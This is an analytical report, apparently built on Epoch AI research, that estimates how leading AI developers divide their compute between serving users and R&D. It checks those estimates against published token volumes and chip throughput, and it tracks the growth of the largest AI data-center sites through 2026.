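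The share is likely to remain uncertain because spending is growing quickly. Anthropic owes suppliers $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, compared with an annual rate of about $39 billion in the third quarter. Its agreements with SpaceX began at $1.25 billion a month and will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Anthropic also expects to use more short-term capacity in the near term.

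The end of 2025 falls between the two half-years in the table, so we can estimate the serving share at that date by averaging them. The average is 36% for paying customers alone and 41% with the highest estimate for free use. At 38%, about 450,000 of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e would have been for serving.

An estimate based on spending gives a similar figure. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most $3.02 billion on serving paying and free users, or about $6 billion a year. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, the price implied by OpenAI's spending in 2025, that would pay for about 400,000 H100e. The true number could be somewhat higher because Anthropic's Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper.

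### Why a share of spending is not a share of chips

Treating 38% of the money as 38% of the chips assumes that serving and research cost the same per H100e, which may not be true. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes software that Anthropic built to assign workloads to different chips across its cloud suppliers, partly to keep costs down. If that software sends most customer requests to the cheapest suitable chips, serving's share of Anthropic's H100e is larger than its share of the bill. If customer requests run on the expensive short-term capacity, serving's share of H100e is smaller than its share of the bill.

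The third quarter shows how large the effect could be. Suppose Anthropic paid about $4.50 per H100e-hour for its $5.0 billion of short-term capacity, roughly what Google has agreed to pay SpaceX, and $1.70 for the other $4.9 billion. Over the quarter's 2,208 hours, the short-term spending would have bought about 500,000 H100e and the rest about 1.3 million, so half of the spending would have bought 28% of the capacity. Anthropic's average short-term price may well be lower than Google's.

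Firms that own their chips have even lower costs. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's latest TPU costs 44% less per hour to own and run than an Nvidia GB200 of similar speed. Google also avoids paying a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI infers that DeepMind's cost may be under $1 per H100e-hour, so a dollar of Google's spending buys much more capacity than a dollar of OpenAI's.

The remaining 66% of Anthropic's compute includes its own employees' use of Claude, which is inference but doesn't serve users. Counting that use with research is right for the serving-to-cluster ratio, but it means that more chips run finished models than serve users, and that Anthropic trains models on less than 66% of its compute.

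Research and development (R&D) expenses are a poor guide to research computing because they also include staff and data. The finance newsletter OnlyCFO (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1* that Anthropic's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of revenue) would be about 55.5% for the first half of 2026 if half of its R&D expenses counted as a cost of revenue. That margin implies total R&D expenses of about $9.7 billion, of which compute made up roughly 60%. At OpenAI in 2025, compute made up about 42% of R&D expenses, or $8 billion of $19 billion.

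OnlyCFO wanted to test how much Anthropic's margins depend on leaving model development out of the cost of revenue. Models less than six months old brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue, so Anthropic must keep developing new ones to maintain its sales. An investor might reasonably treat some of that development as a cost of serving. That accounting choice doesn't change how many chips serve users, because a chip training next quarter's model is unavailable to today's customers.

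The chips that cloud partners use to sell Claude appear in Anthropic's cost of revenue, which creates another mismatch. Anthropic paid these partners $360 million in 2025 for their share of the sales. From this, Epoch AI estimates that partners brought in 20% to 25% of the revenue from Claude and used about 10% of Anthropic's total compute. Both estimates can be right only if inference took 40% to 50% of all compute, which agrees with the 44% ceiling for the first half of 2025.

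OpenAI's figures leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's high estimate for these chips is a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, or about 430,000 H100e. Including them would raise the number serving OpenAI's models from 870,000 to 1.3 million H100e, and the serving share from 50% to 60%. Removing partners' chips from Anthropic's total would lower its serving share from 38% to about 31%. Whether partners' chips are counted for both companies or for neither, OpenAI devotes a larger share to serving, and the gap is wider than in the companies' own accounts.

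### Google: half goes to Cloud, but Cloud is not serving

Google's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute would go to Google Cloud in 2025, and just over half in 2026. She did not specify whether she was measuring electrical power, money or computing speed. The share could depend on the measure, since Google's TPUs and Nvidia GPUs differ in cost and in speed per watt.

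The Cloud half differs from Google's serving share. Customers who rent TPUs from Google Cloud may use them to train models, and Anthropic, one of Google's largest customers, does both training and serving. Google also runs its consumer Gemini app and the AI answers in Google Search outside the Cloud half. Epoch AI's median estimates divide Google's 3.42 million running H100e as follows.

| Use | H100e, end of 2025 | Serving or R&D? |
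|---|---|---|
| Cloud: chips rented to outside customers, and other companies' models | 1.11 million | both, in unknown proportions |
| Cloud: Gemini for businesses | 0.60 million | serving |
| Internal: DeepMind's research and consumer Gemini | 0.97 million | both |
| Internal: advertising, recommendations and other products | 0.74 million | both |

Only the capacity for Gemini for businesses clearly serves users. The 0.60 million figure for it is uncertain because DeepMind's share of the Cloud half could plausibly be from 20% to 61%.

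How much of the 0.97 million serves consumers depends on how much DeepMind needs for research, which can be roughly estimated from Alphabet's spending. At the end of 2025, Alphabet's budget line for shared AI research was about $17 billion to $22 billion a year, and Epoch AI attributes perhaps $15 billion to $20 billion of that to AI. If 42% to 60% of the AI portion paid for compute, as at OpenAI and Anthropic, DeepMind spent $6 billion to $12 billion a year on research chips. At about $8,700 per H100e for a year, that would pay for 0.7 million to 1.4 million H100e.

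The upper part of this range cannot be right if the table's estimates are correct. At that level, DeepMind's research would need more than all of the 0.97 million and leave nothing for consumers, yet Google's Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly users by August 2026, according to Sacra. Either DeepMind's research needs are near the lower end of the range, or Google gives DeepMind more of its internal half than Epoch AI's median of 57%.

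If DeepMind split its computing capacity evenly between serving and research, as OpenAI does, it would use about 0.79 million H100e to serve Gemini, with 0.60 million for businesses and about 0.2 million for consumers. That would leave just under 0.8 million for research, which fits the lower end of the spending estimate. But this evidence is weak, because the even split comes from a competitor with a quite different business. A serving share as low as a third would be consistent with SemiAnalysis' view that DeepMind's training takes a very large part of Google's fleet.

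### Meta: recommendation systems as well as chatbots

Meta uses its accelerators to choose posts and advertisements for billions of people, and this was their main use before it began spending heavily on language models. Meta attributes much of its 2025 growth to the trillions of recommendations it makes with AI each day. Its advertising business brings in over $200 billion a year, so a small improvement in the recommendations is worth a lot of computing power.

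In mid-2025, analysts on a podcast estimated that recommendation systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs. SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the capacity Meta added in 2025 to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops its frontier models. These estimates may not be independent, and neither comes from Meta.

Meta said most of its 2025 capital spending would go to its core business, but a calculation by Epoch AI shows that this sets no useful minimum for the recommendation systems' share of AI equipment spending. If 70% of capital spending went to AI equipment and the other 30% all went to the core business, a core business total of 51% would include only 21% for AI equipment, which is 30% of all AI equipment spending. If AI equipment made up 60% of capital spending, the share would be about 18%. The share could also be much higher, because the core business may have received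 far more than 51%.

Epoch AI assigns about 48% of Meta's fleet, or about 830,000 H100e, to the core business. This share is partly serving capacity and partly R&D capacity, because Meta must train its recommendation systems before they can serve anyone. Meta has trained large ones on thousands of GPUs, using transformers, the same type of neural network that language models use.

Google and Meta both published figures in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, on how they divided machine-learning resources between training and inference. Patterson, Gonzalez, Hölzle and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, reported that inference used about three-fifths of Google's machine-learning energy from 2019 to 2021 and training two-fifths. At Meta, Wu, Raghavendra, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainable AI*, divided the power capacity of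 its AI infrastructure into about 10% for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for inference. Both companies mainly ran search, translation and recommendation models for very large numbers of users. Their figures are the best published guide to this split for recommendation systems, but they have little bearing on how a frontier lab divides its chips now.

If 70% of the capacity for Meta's recommendation systems went to serving, that would have been about 580,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Applying Google's 60% to its 0.74 million H100e for advertising and other internal products gives about 440,000. These figures are rough because both companies have since adopted larger recommendation models, which may need a different balance of training and serving.

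For Meta Superintelligence Labs, there isn't even an old figure for how compute was split between serving and other uses. Its models run Meta's AI assistant, but it was also trying to catch up with competitors, and Mark Zuckerberg promised its staff "by far the greatest compute per researcher". This suggests a lower serving share than OpenAI's. Assuming 30% gives about 300,000 H100e, but anything from 15% to 50% is plausible.

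### SpaceXAI: a hint in its parent's accounts

SpaceX's share-sale filing covers an "AI" segment that combines SpaceXAI and X (formerly Twitter). Epoch AI uses the filing to estimate how much cloud capacity SpaceXAI rents, but two of its lines are also a clue to how SpaceXAI divides its computing. Between 2024 and 2025, spending on infrastructure and cloud computing rose by $1.44 billion for R&D and by $412 million for cost of revenue, so cost of revenue accounted for about 22% of the increase.

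If 22% of SpaceXAI's capacity served users, its serving fleet was about 140,000 H100e at the end of 2025. There are several reasons to doubt this number:

- These amounts are increases, and the filing does not give the 2024 starting point for either line.
- Some of the increase in cost of revenue may come from running X, which accounted for most of the segment's cost of revenue in 2024.
- Infrastructure spending includes the wear on buildings and networks.
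- The depreciation of the GPUs themselves, which rose by another $1.67 billion, is a separate line.

Still, a low share is plausible, because SpaceXAI built two of the world's largest AI campuses before it had enough customers to fill them. The capacity that SpaceX has since rented out serves other companies' users or research, so it does not count as SpaceXAI's serving capacity.

### Microsoft and Amazon: mostly other companies' work

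No published estimate divides Microsoft's or Amazon's accelerators between serving and R&D. Both companies rent most of their accelerators to customers, who decide how to use them. Nvidia disclosed that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue in the year to January 2026 by buying cloud services from its customers. OpenAI describes itself in almost the same words, so a meaningful part of what Nvidia sold to Microsoft and other cloud companies was probably for OpenAI.

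Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said on the company's January 2026 earnings call that new GPUs go first to Microsoft's own products, such as the Copilot assistants for office work and programming, and then to its research teams. Azure, its cloud service, gets the remainder. She added that Azure, which grew 39%, would have grown more than 40% if Microsoft had given it all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters. This suggests that Microsoft kept a meaningful number of new chips for itself, but calculating the share would require knowing how much revenue each GPU brings in.

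The capacity Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models is the only part with a published size, at most about 430,000 H100e. That would be about 12% of the chips Microsoft owns. Its total capacity is larger because it also rents chips from other companies, and it was almost certainly the customer that provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in February 2026 that most of the roughly $200 billion Amazon planned to invest that year would go to Amazon Web Services, its cloud business, and that it was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could install it. This suggests that the capacity is going to customers rather than to Amazon's own models. Anthropic is the largest customer, and Epoch AI estimates that it was using 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium at two Amazon campuses by the end of 2025, equal to 20% to 28% of all the accelerators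 Amazon owned.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic's computing and also compete with it. In its S-1, Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to Forlini. Hood's account of how Microsoft allocates GPUs suggests that Microsoft already does this routinely.

The chips that Amazon and Microsoft rent to Anthropic and OpenAI are already counted in those developers' totals. No usable estimate exists for the rest of Amazon's and Microsoft's serving, which covers Amazon's own models, the Copilot products and the many smaller customers.

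### Serving capacity at the end of 2025

Each central estimate in the table is the developer's running capacity multiplied by its serving share. Each range runs from the low end of the capacity interval times the lowest plausible share to the high end times the highest. Capacity and share are unlikely to both be at the same extreme, so the ranges are wider than 90% intervals. The lowest and highest shares are judgements based on the evidence above.

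The central estimates for the five frontier developers add up to about 2.55 million H100e, or 42% of the 6.1 million they had running. The sum excludes the recommendation systems and Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI's models.

| Firm and use | Capacity in use (H100e) | Share that serves users | Serving capacity (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Evidence for the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 50% (40–60%) | 0.87 million | 0.50–1.31 million | fair |
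| Google, Gemini | 1.58 million | 50% (33–60%) | 0.79 million | 0.33–1.53 million | weak |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 38% (27–49%) | 0.45 million | 0.23–0.84 million | good |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 30% (15–50%) | 0.30 million | 0.09–0.82 million | guess |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 22% (10–40%) | 0.14 million | 0.06–0.31 million | weak |
| Meta, recommendation systems | 0.83 million | 70% (50–80%) | 0.58 million | 0.12–1.2 million | guess, from a 2022 split |
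| Microsoft, hosting OpenAI's models | unknown | all | no central estimate | up to 0.43 million | weak |
| Amazon, excluding Claude | unknown | unknown | no estimate | no estimate | none |

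## Do token counts give the same answer?

The serving estimates so far come from spending and electricity. Token counts offer a separate check. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and several companies have said how many they process. Dividing that volume by what one chip can handle gives the number of chips a firm needs:

serving capacity (H100e) = tokens processed per second ÷ tokens per second per H100e at full load ÷ average load

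Average load is the share of the fleet's maximum output that users request over a day, including quiet hours. Suppose a firm processes 10 million tokens a second and one H100e can handle 10,000. It needs 1,000 H100e if they are always busy, or 2,000 if the average load is 50%.

Token counts give a lower answer than the accounts. For Google at the end of 2025, token counts suggest between 40,000 and 600,000 H100e, compared with the earlier estimate of 790,000 for serving Gemini. The range is wide because the number of tokens per second per H100e depends on the kind of token, the model and the chip.

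### Why some tokens cost more than others

Input tokens are the text a model reads, and output tokens are the text it writes. Writing a token takes much more chip time than reading one, because the chips process all of a prompt's tokens together but must read the whole model out of memory again for each new token.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how long a rack of 72 GB200s takes to process input and output tokens for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model takes up about 500 gigabytes, which the rack can read in 0.87 milliseconds. If 869 users each send an 8,000-token prompt and get a 1,000-token answer, the rack at its peak speeds takes 0.87 seconds to process the prompts, about 7 million tokens, and 1.3 seconds to write the answers, 0.87 million tokens. An output token therefore uses about 12 times as much of the rack's time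 as an input token.

All 869 users share the work each time the chips read the model from memory, so a chip handles far more tokens when it serves many people at once. Beyond about 870 users, the rack's total output stops rising and each user's answer arrives more slowly. Operators can also raise output by starting on the next group's prompts while the chips wait for memory, and by having a small model draft several tokens for the main model to check in one pass. Drafting triples the writing speed and raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times.

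Cached tokens are input that the chips have already processed. A coding agent, a program that works through a task by calling a model repeatedly, resends its whole history with each call. The chips can keep their intermediate results, called the KV cache, and reload them instead of recalculating. The cache still uses memory, but it saves most of the arithmetic. Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 4.7 reflect these differences: $25 per million output tokens, $5 for new input and $0.50 for cached input.

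Cached tokens now make up more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. A company whose customers switch from chatbots to agents can therefore report several times as many tokens without needing several times as many chips.

### How many tokens do companies process?

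Companies publish token counts irregularly and do not count the same things. The table converts some of their figures to tokens per second.

| Company | Published volume | Tokens per second | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.2 billion a second, by May 2026 | 1.2 billion | all its platforms, probably input and output |
| Fireworks AI | 40 trillion a day, July 2026 | 460 million | models it hosts for other companies |
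| OpenAI | 8.6 trillion a day, October 2025 | 100 million | developers' use through its API, not ChatGPT |
| Microsoft | 50 trillion a month, March 2025 | 19 million | its Azure AI services |

The figure for Fireworks AI, a startup, comes from I/O Fund, an investment research site. Fireworks handled more than a third as many tokens as Google, almost certainly with far less than a third of the chips. Its customers may send longer prompts, reuse more of them or choose smaller models, and a token count doesn't account for these differences.

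OpenAI's and Microsoft's figures are too old and incomplete for estimating the size of either company's fleet. Google's are better because they cover all its products and go back further. Google reported 480 trillion tokens for April 2025 (about 185 million a second) and 1.3 quadrillion a month in October 2025 (about 495 million a second). Assuming a steady rise from October to the 2026 figure, it was processing about 700 million a second at the end of December 2025, the date of the estimate based on its accounts.

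### How many tokens can a chip handle?

The main public source is InferenceX, a set of serving tests that SemiAnalysis runs on many kinds of chip. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes one type of test that uses fixed-length requests and another, AgentX, that imitates coding agents. A chip's measured speed depends on how many users it serves at once, so no single figure describes it.

Epoch AI's May estimate starts from the chips' specifications and corrects them using 111 InferenceX runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design as K2.6. In the best fit, the chips reach 65% of their peak calculating speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, and lose 5 milliseconds at each step. This lowers the estimated output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

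Epoch AI then applies the corrected model to all the GB200s and GB300s (a later version with more memory) sold by the end of 2025. These 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s are equivalent to about 8.6 million H100e. The first two columns below give the results, and the other two give those results divided by 8.6 million.

| Tokens in and out per request | Output tokens per second, all these chips | Output tokens per second per H100e | All tokens per second per H100e |
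|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 20 billion | 2,300 | 21,000 |
| 25,000 in, 1,000 out | 6 billion | 700 | 18,000 |
| 128,000 in, 1,000 out | 500 million | 58 | 7,500 |

Output per chip falls 40-fold from the shortest requests to the longest, but total tokens, input plus output, fall less than threefold. This makes Google's published figure easier to interpret, because it probably combines input and output. However, these speeds go beyond what anyone had tested. The largest tests in the data used far fewer chips than a full rack, and before the correction the model's speeds were on average five times too high.

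Older chips do much worse. In AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions, a GB300 supported 57.5 agents at once and an H200 supported 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. That is a 41-fold difference, though the chips' 8-bit speeds differ only about 2.5-fold. The test used DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model, and the result may not apply to smaller models. NVIDIA, which sells both chips and provided the comparison, credits the result to the fast links among the rack's 72 GPUs.

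Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, gives a smaller gap. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 cached tokens and adds about 1,000 new ones. It accounts for computing speed, memory size, memory speed, links between chips and support for 4-bit formats. On this index, a GB300 has 8 times the capacity of an H200, or about 3.2 times as much per H100e.

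### Google's serving capacity from its tokens

Both cases below start from Google's 700 million tokens a second at the end of 2025. The low case assumes short requests, modern chips and a high average load. The high case assumes very long requests and chips only as good at serving as H200s. Google has not published its average load, so the 80% and 50% loads are guesses.

| | Low case | High case |
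|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 700 million | 700 million |
| Tokens in and out per request | 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 128,000 in, 1,000 out |
| Tokens per second per H100e, Blackwell chips | 21,000 | 7,500 |
| After allowing for older chips | 21,000 | 2,300 |
| Average load | 80% | 50% |
| Serving capacity needed | 42,000 H100e | 600,000 H100e |

The estimate from Google's accounts was 790,000 H100e, with a range of 330,000 to 1.53 million. The high case falls inside that range, but the low case is about a nineteenth of the central estimate. If Google used 790,000 H100e, each handled about 890 tokens a second on average, or 4% of the rate Epoch AI's model gives for short requests on Blackwell chips.

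The high case's 128,000-token prompts also cannot be typical, because many of Google's tokens come from summaries in Search, which presumably have short inputs. Reconciling the two estimates therefore requires another explanation for the missing chips.

Model size could explain much of the difference. Google doesn't publish the size of its Gemini models, and the calculation treats all of them as if they were Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that Kimi is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but probably larger than GPT-5.4 mini. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro. With frontier models, the same chips could run only 33 million to 171 million, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. By these estimates, frontier models need 11 to 58 times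 as much hardware per agent as DeepSeek V4 Pro. If Google's average token needed 11 times as much hardware as a Kimi token, the low case would rise to about 460,000 H100e. But Google probably uses small models for Search, which would lower the estimate.

Google also generates images and video, and a few seconds of video take far more computing than a page of text. Google's published total doesn't show whether this work is included or how Google converts video into tokens. Some chips also sit in reserve for peaks in demand or breakdowns, or hold less popular models, so the true average load could be well below 50%. Recommendation systems can't explain the gap for Google, because the 790,000 covers only Gemini. At Meta, they may take 580,000 H100e without adding to any published token count.

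The throughput figures are probably too high for real fleets. Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimates that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. By Epoch AI's figures, the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could handle more than 30 times that load with short requests, and 13 times even if every request had a 128,000-token prompt. With that much spare capacity, few companies would be short of chips, yet Anthropic has cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and says demand exceeds its compute. Training and research use many of those chips, but not nearly enough to account for a factor of 13. Real services must be producing far fewer tokens per chip than Epoch AI's figures imply, or running models that need much more compute per token than Kimi.

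Estimates from the companies' accounts deserve more weight than those from token counts, especially for Anthropic and OpenAI. The ranges from the accounts run to about a factor of two either side of the central estimate, while the two token cases for Google differ by a factor of 14. OpenAI's published volume leaves out ChatGPT, and the same two cases applied to its API give only 6,000 to 85,000 H100e, against 870,000 from its spending. Anthropic's filing makes a token check unnecessary. The check is useful for Google, because the serving share in its estimate was an even split borrowed from OpenAI. Token counts make the lower half of Google's range look only slightly more likely than the upper half, because they miss many of the chips' uses.

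### Is demand for tokens growing faster than capacity?

Token counts may be more useful for measuring growth than for sizing fleets, because some of the unknowns matter less if they stay the same from year to year. Epoch AI's May estimate, by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, is that supply grows 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size and demand grows about 10-fold, based on the totals from Google and Exponential View. They conclude that a shortage is likely near, particularly for coding agents and other work with long prompts. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), articles in this series give their authors' opinions, not those of Epoch AI as a whole.

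Their other measure of demand starts from software engineers, who use AI most heavily. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which works out at about 1 million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. About 47% of the world's 30 million or so software engineers use AI daily. If they all used it at Meta's rate, they would need about 200 million output tokens a second, and at Apple's limit they would need about 4 billion. The chips could supply 500 million a second with 128,000-token prompts, which is too few for most of that range, and 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts, which is enough for all of it.

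This calculation estimates what engineers might want, but most of them don't use AI that much. The tenfold growth is also a doubtful measure of computing work. Google's figures show roughly 6.5-fold growth between April 2025 and spring 2026. On OpenRouter, cached tokens account for nearly all of the relative growth in usage, according to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenRouter investor quoted by Tom's Hardware. Chips process a cached token much faster than a new one, so demand for computing has probably grown more slowly than the token totals.

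Epoch AI's October estimate raises the opposite possibility, that companies will have more chips than customers need. Li and Bye start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to each AI chip, because it limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They convert the shipments into a number of GB300s and multiply by the number of agents each could run. An agent here is one session that runs without stopping, so it works 168 hours a week, about as many as four full-time employees. The result is 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents, which would work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees.

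To see whether customers would pay for that much work, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the chips serve paying users, a share they call conservative. At current API prices, those chips would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Developers would then have to lower their prices, find many more customers or use the chips for something else. The serving share at the five frontier developers was about 42% at the end of 2025, which would roughly double the calculated revenue.

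The two estimates can both be right, because the May one describes a shortage in 2026 and the October one covers hardware that firms will install over the next two years. Neither includes a reliable forecast of demand. The October range for frontier models also has weaker evidence behind it than the DeepSeek figure, because outsiders can't run closed models on their own chips.

The best evidence on supply is Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), which applies the Inference Performance Index to all the AI chips sold so far. Li finds that the chips' combined capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their combined peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. An average H100e could therefore serve about 77% more agent work in mid-2026 than a year earlier, so a firm would need fewer H100e to serve the same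 number of users.

Most of the improvement came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the GB200 and GB300. By mid-2026, they supplied about 73% of the world's capacity for running agents but 50% of its peak 8-bit speed, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report in the Russian trade press. The index measures what the hardware could do with good software. In a test with Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, a GB300 delivered about half the throughput the index's method implies. If other chips fall short by a similar proportion, the 4.6-fold growth still holds, but the absolute capacity is about half the index's figure.

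Growth is likely to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips have about 2.2 times the agent capacity of a GB300, a smaller gain than the 8-fold increase from the H200 to the GB300.

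## How large are the biggest training clusters and runs?

The largest known AI site had about 80,000 H100e in August 2024 and nearly 1.5 million at the end of November 2026. Outsiders measure whole sites because companies seldom say how many chips they can use on one model. Training runs are harder to measure. According to Epoch AI, the largest run with a published estimate took about 5×10^26 FLOP and produced Grok 4, which SpaceXAI released in 2025.

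### The record for a single site

Epoch AI has worked out which site had the most computing power at each date from August 2024 to May 2026. The last two rows of the table add later estimates, from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* for June 2026 and an Epoch AI ranking for November.

| Date | Largest site | Owner of the chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
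| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 |
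| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |

The record for the largest site grew 3.3-fold a year through May 2026, doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI refitted this trend 1,000 times, randomly varying each site's size and opening date within their margins of error. In 90% of the results, growth was between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling time of 5 to 10 months. Extending the central trend gives about 1.46 million H100e for the end of November 2026, very close to the estimate for Colossus 2. The record has grown faster than the world's total AI capacity, which grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, so the largest site holds a growing share of that capacity.

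Epoch AI does not expect any site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expects two sites to bring the record back to the trend: QTS Cedar Rapids, with about 3.5 million H100e in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion, with about 3.7 million at the start of 2028.

Ranking sites by power gives a different order. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put New Carlisle first with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, which made it the largest by both power and computing speed. New Carlisle is second by power but third by computing speed, with 818,000 H100e to Abilene's 1,019,000, because its Trainium2 chips provide less computing per megawatt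 than Abilene's Nvidia chips.

The largest planned site is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts. Epoch AI expects Microsoft to finish it in 2028, although its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) had forecast September 2027. The 2025 forecast for Colossus 2, 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026, was more accurate.

### How outsiders estimate a site's size

Large AI sites are hard to hide because they produce so much heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors or on the roof. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans on satellite images. It estimates each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of similar products, and then calculates:

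IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from things other than computers, such as power supplies and lighting. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The method gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling from these towers and fans, almost exactly the capacity on the building's permit.

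If the company has not disclosed its chips, Epoch AI converts the power into H100e by assuming the site holds the chip types its owner was buying about a quarter earlier.

Permits and company statements can be used to check power estimates. Data centers usually need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the generators' total capacity is often close to the site's peak demand, though this is less reliable at the largest sites. For Abilene, Epoch AI found six sources with figures between 139 and 190 megawatts of total power per building and settled on 147. About 103 megawatts of that is IT power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. In September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, or 103 per building, the same as Epoch AI's IT power figure.

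The estimate for Colossus 2 in June 2026 is better than most because it uses chip counts. SpaceX's S-1 lists about 110,000 GB200s in the first phase, 110,000 GB300s in the second and at least 220,000 more GB300s in the third. The total is at least 440,000 GPUs, or 1.11 million H100e at 2.53 H100e per GPU. Satellite and drone images of the cooling equipment and gas turbines suggest that the third phase was running by mid-June.

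Epoch AI judges that about 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but it has made larger errors. It once mistook the condensers on a Fairwater Wisconsin building for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

Later evidence can also change which cluster held the record for size. Epoch AI's series put Prometheus at 760,000 H100e in May 2026, but Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* put it at 536,000 in early October, and the estimate had risen to 770,000 by the end of November. If the October figure was right, New Carlisle held the record from March until Colossus 2 passed it in June. This would hardly affect the seven-month doubling time, since the other sites follow the same trend.

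Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's operational AI capacity (30% to 79%) as of early December 2026. It looks for the largest sites first, so a much larger one is unlikely to be missing, but its coverage is uneven:

- Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling equipment outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. At New Carlisle, Epoch AI mostly infers from the state of the roofs and generators when each building opened. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* also cites an interview from October 2025 in which the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running there.
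- Google's sites are visible, but Epoch AI labels Google DeepMind's use of the two largest tracked ones "speculative".
- Sites outside the United States are harder to find and often have no public permits. China's are probably much smaller than the American leaders. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to interpret the satellite images. SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells it privately. Outsiders therefore have few ways to check either company's estimates.

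### Each firm's largest site

The table gives each firm's largest tracked site at the end of 2025 and at the end of November 2026. Microsoft's 2025 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, which raised the earlier estimate from 370,000 to 388,000 H100e. Google's 2026 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)*.

| Firm | Largest site, end of 2025 | H100e | Largest site, November 2026 | H100e |
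|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | New Carlisle | 471,000 | New Carlisle | 818,000 |
| Microsoft | Fairwater Atlanta | 388,000 | Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 |
| SpaceXAI | Colossus 2 | 278,000 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |
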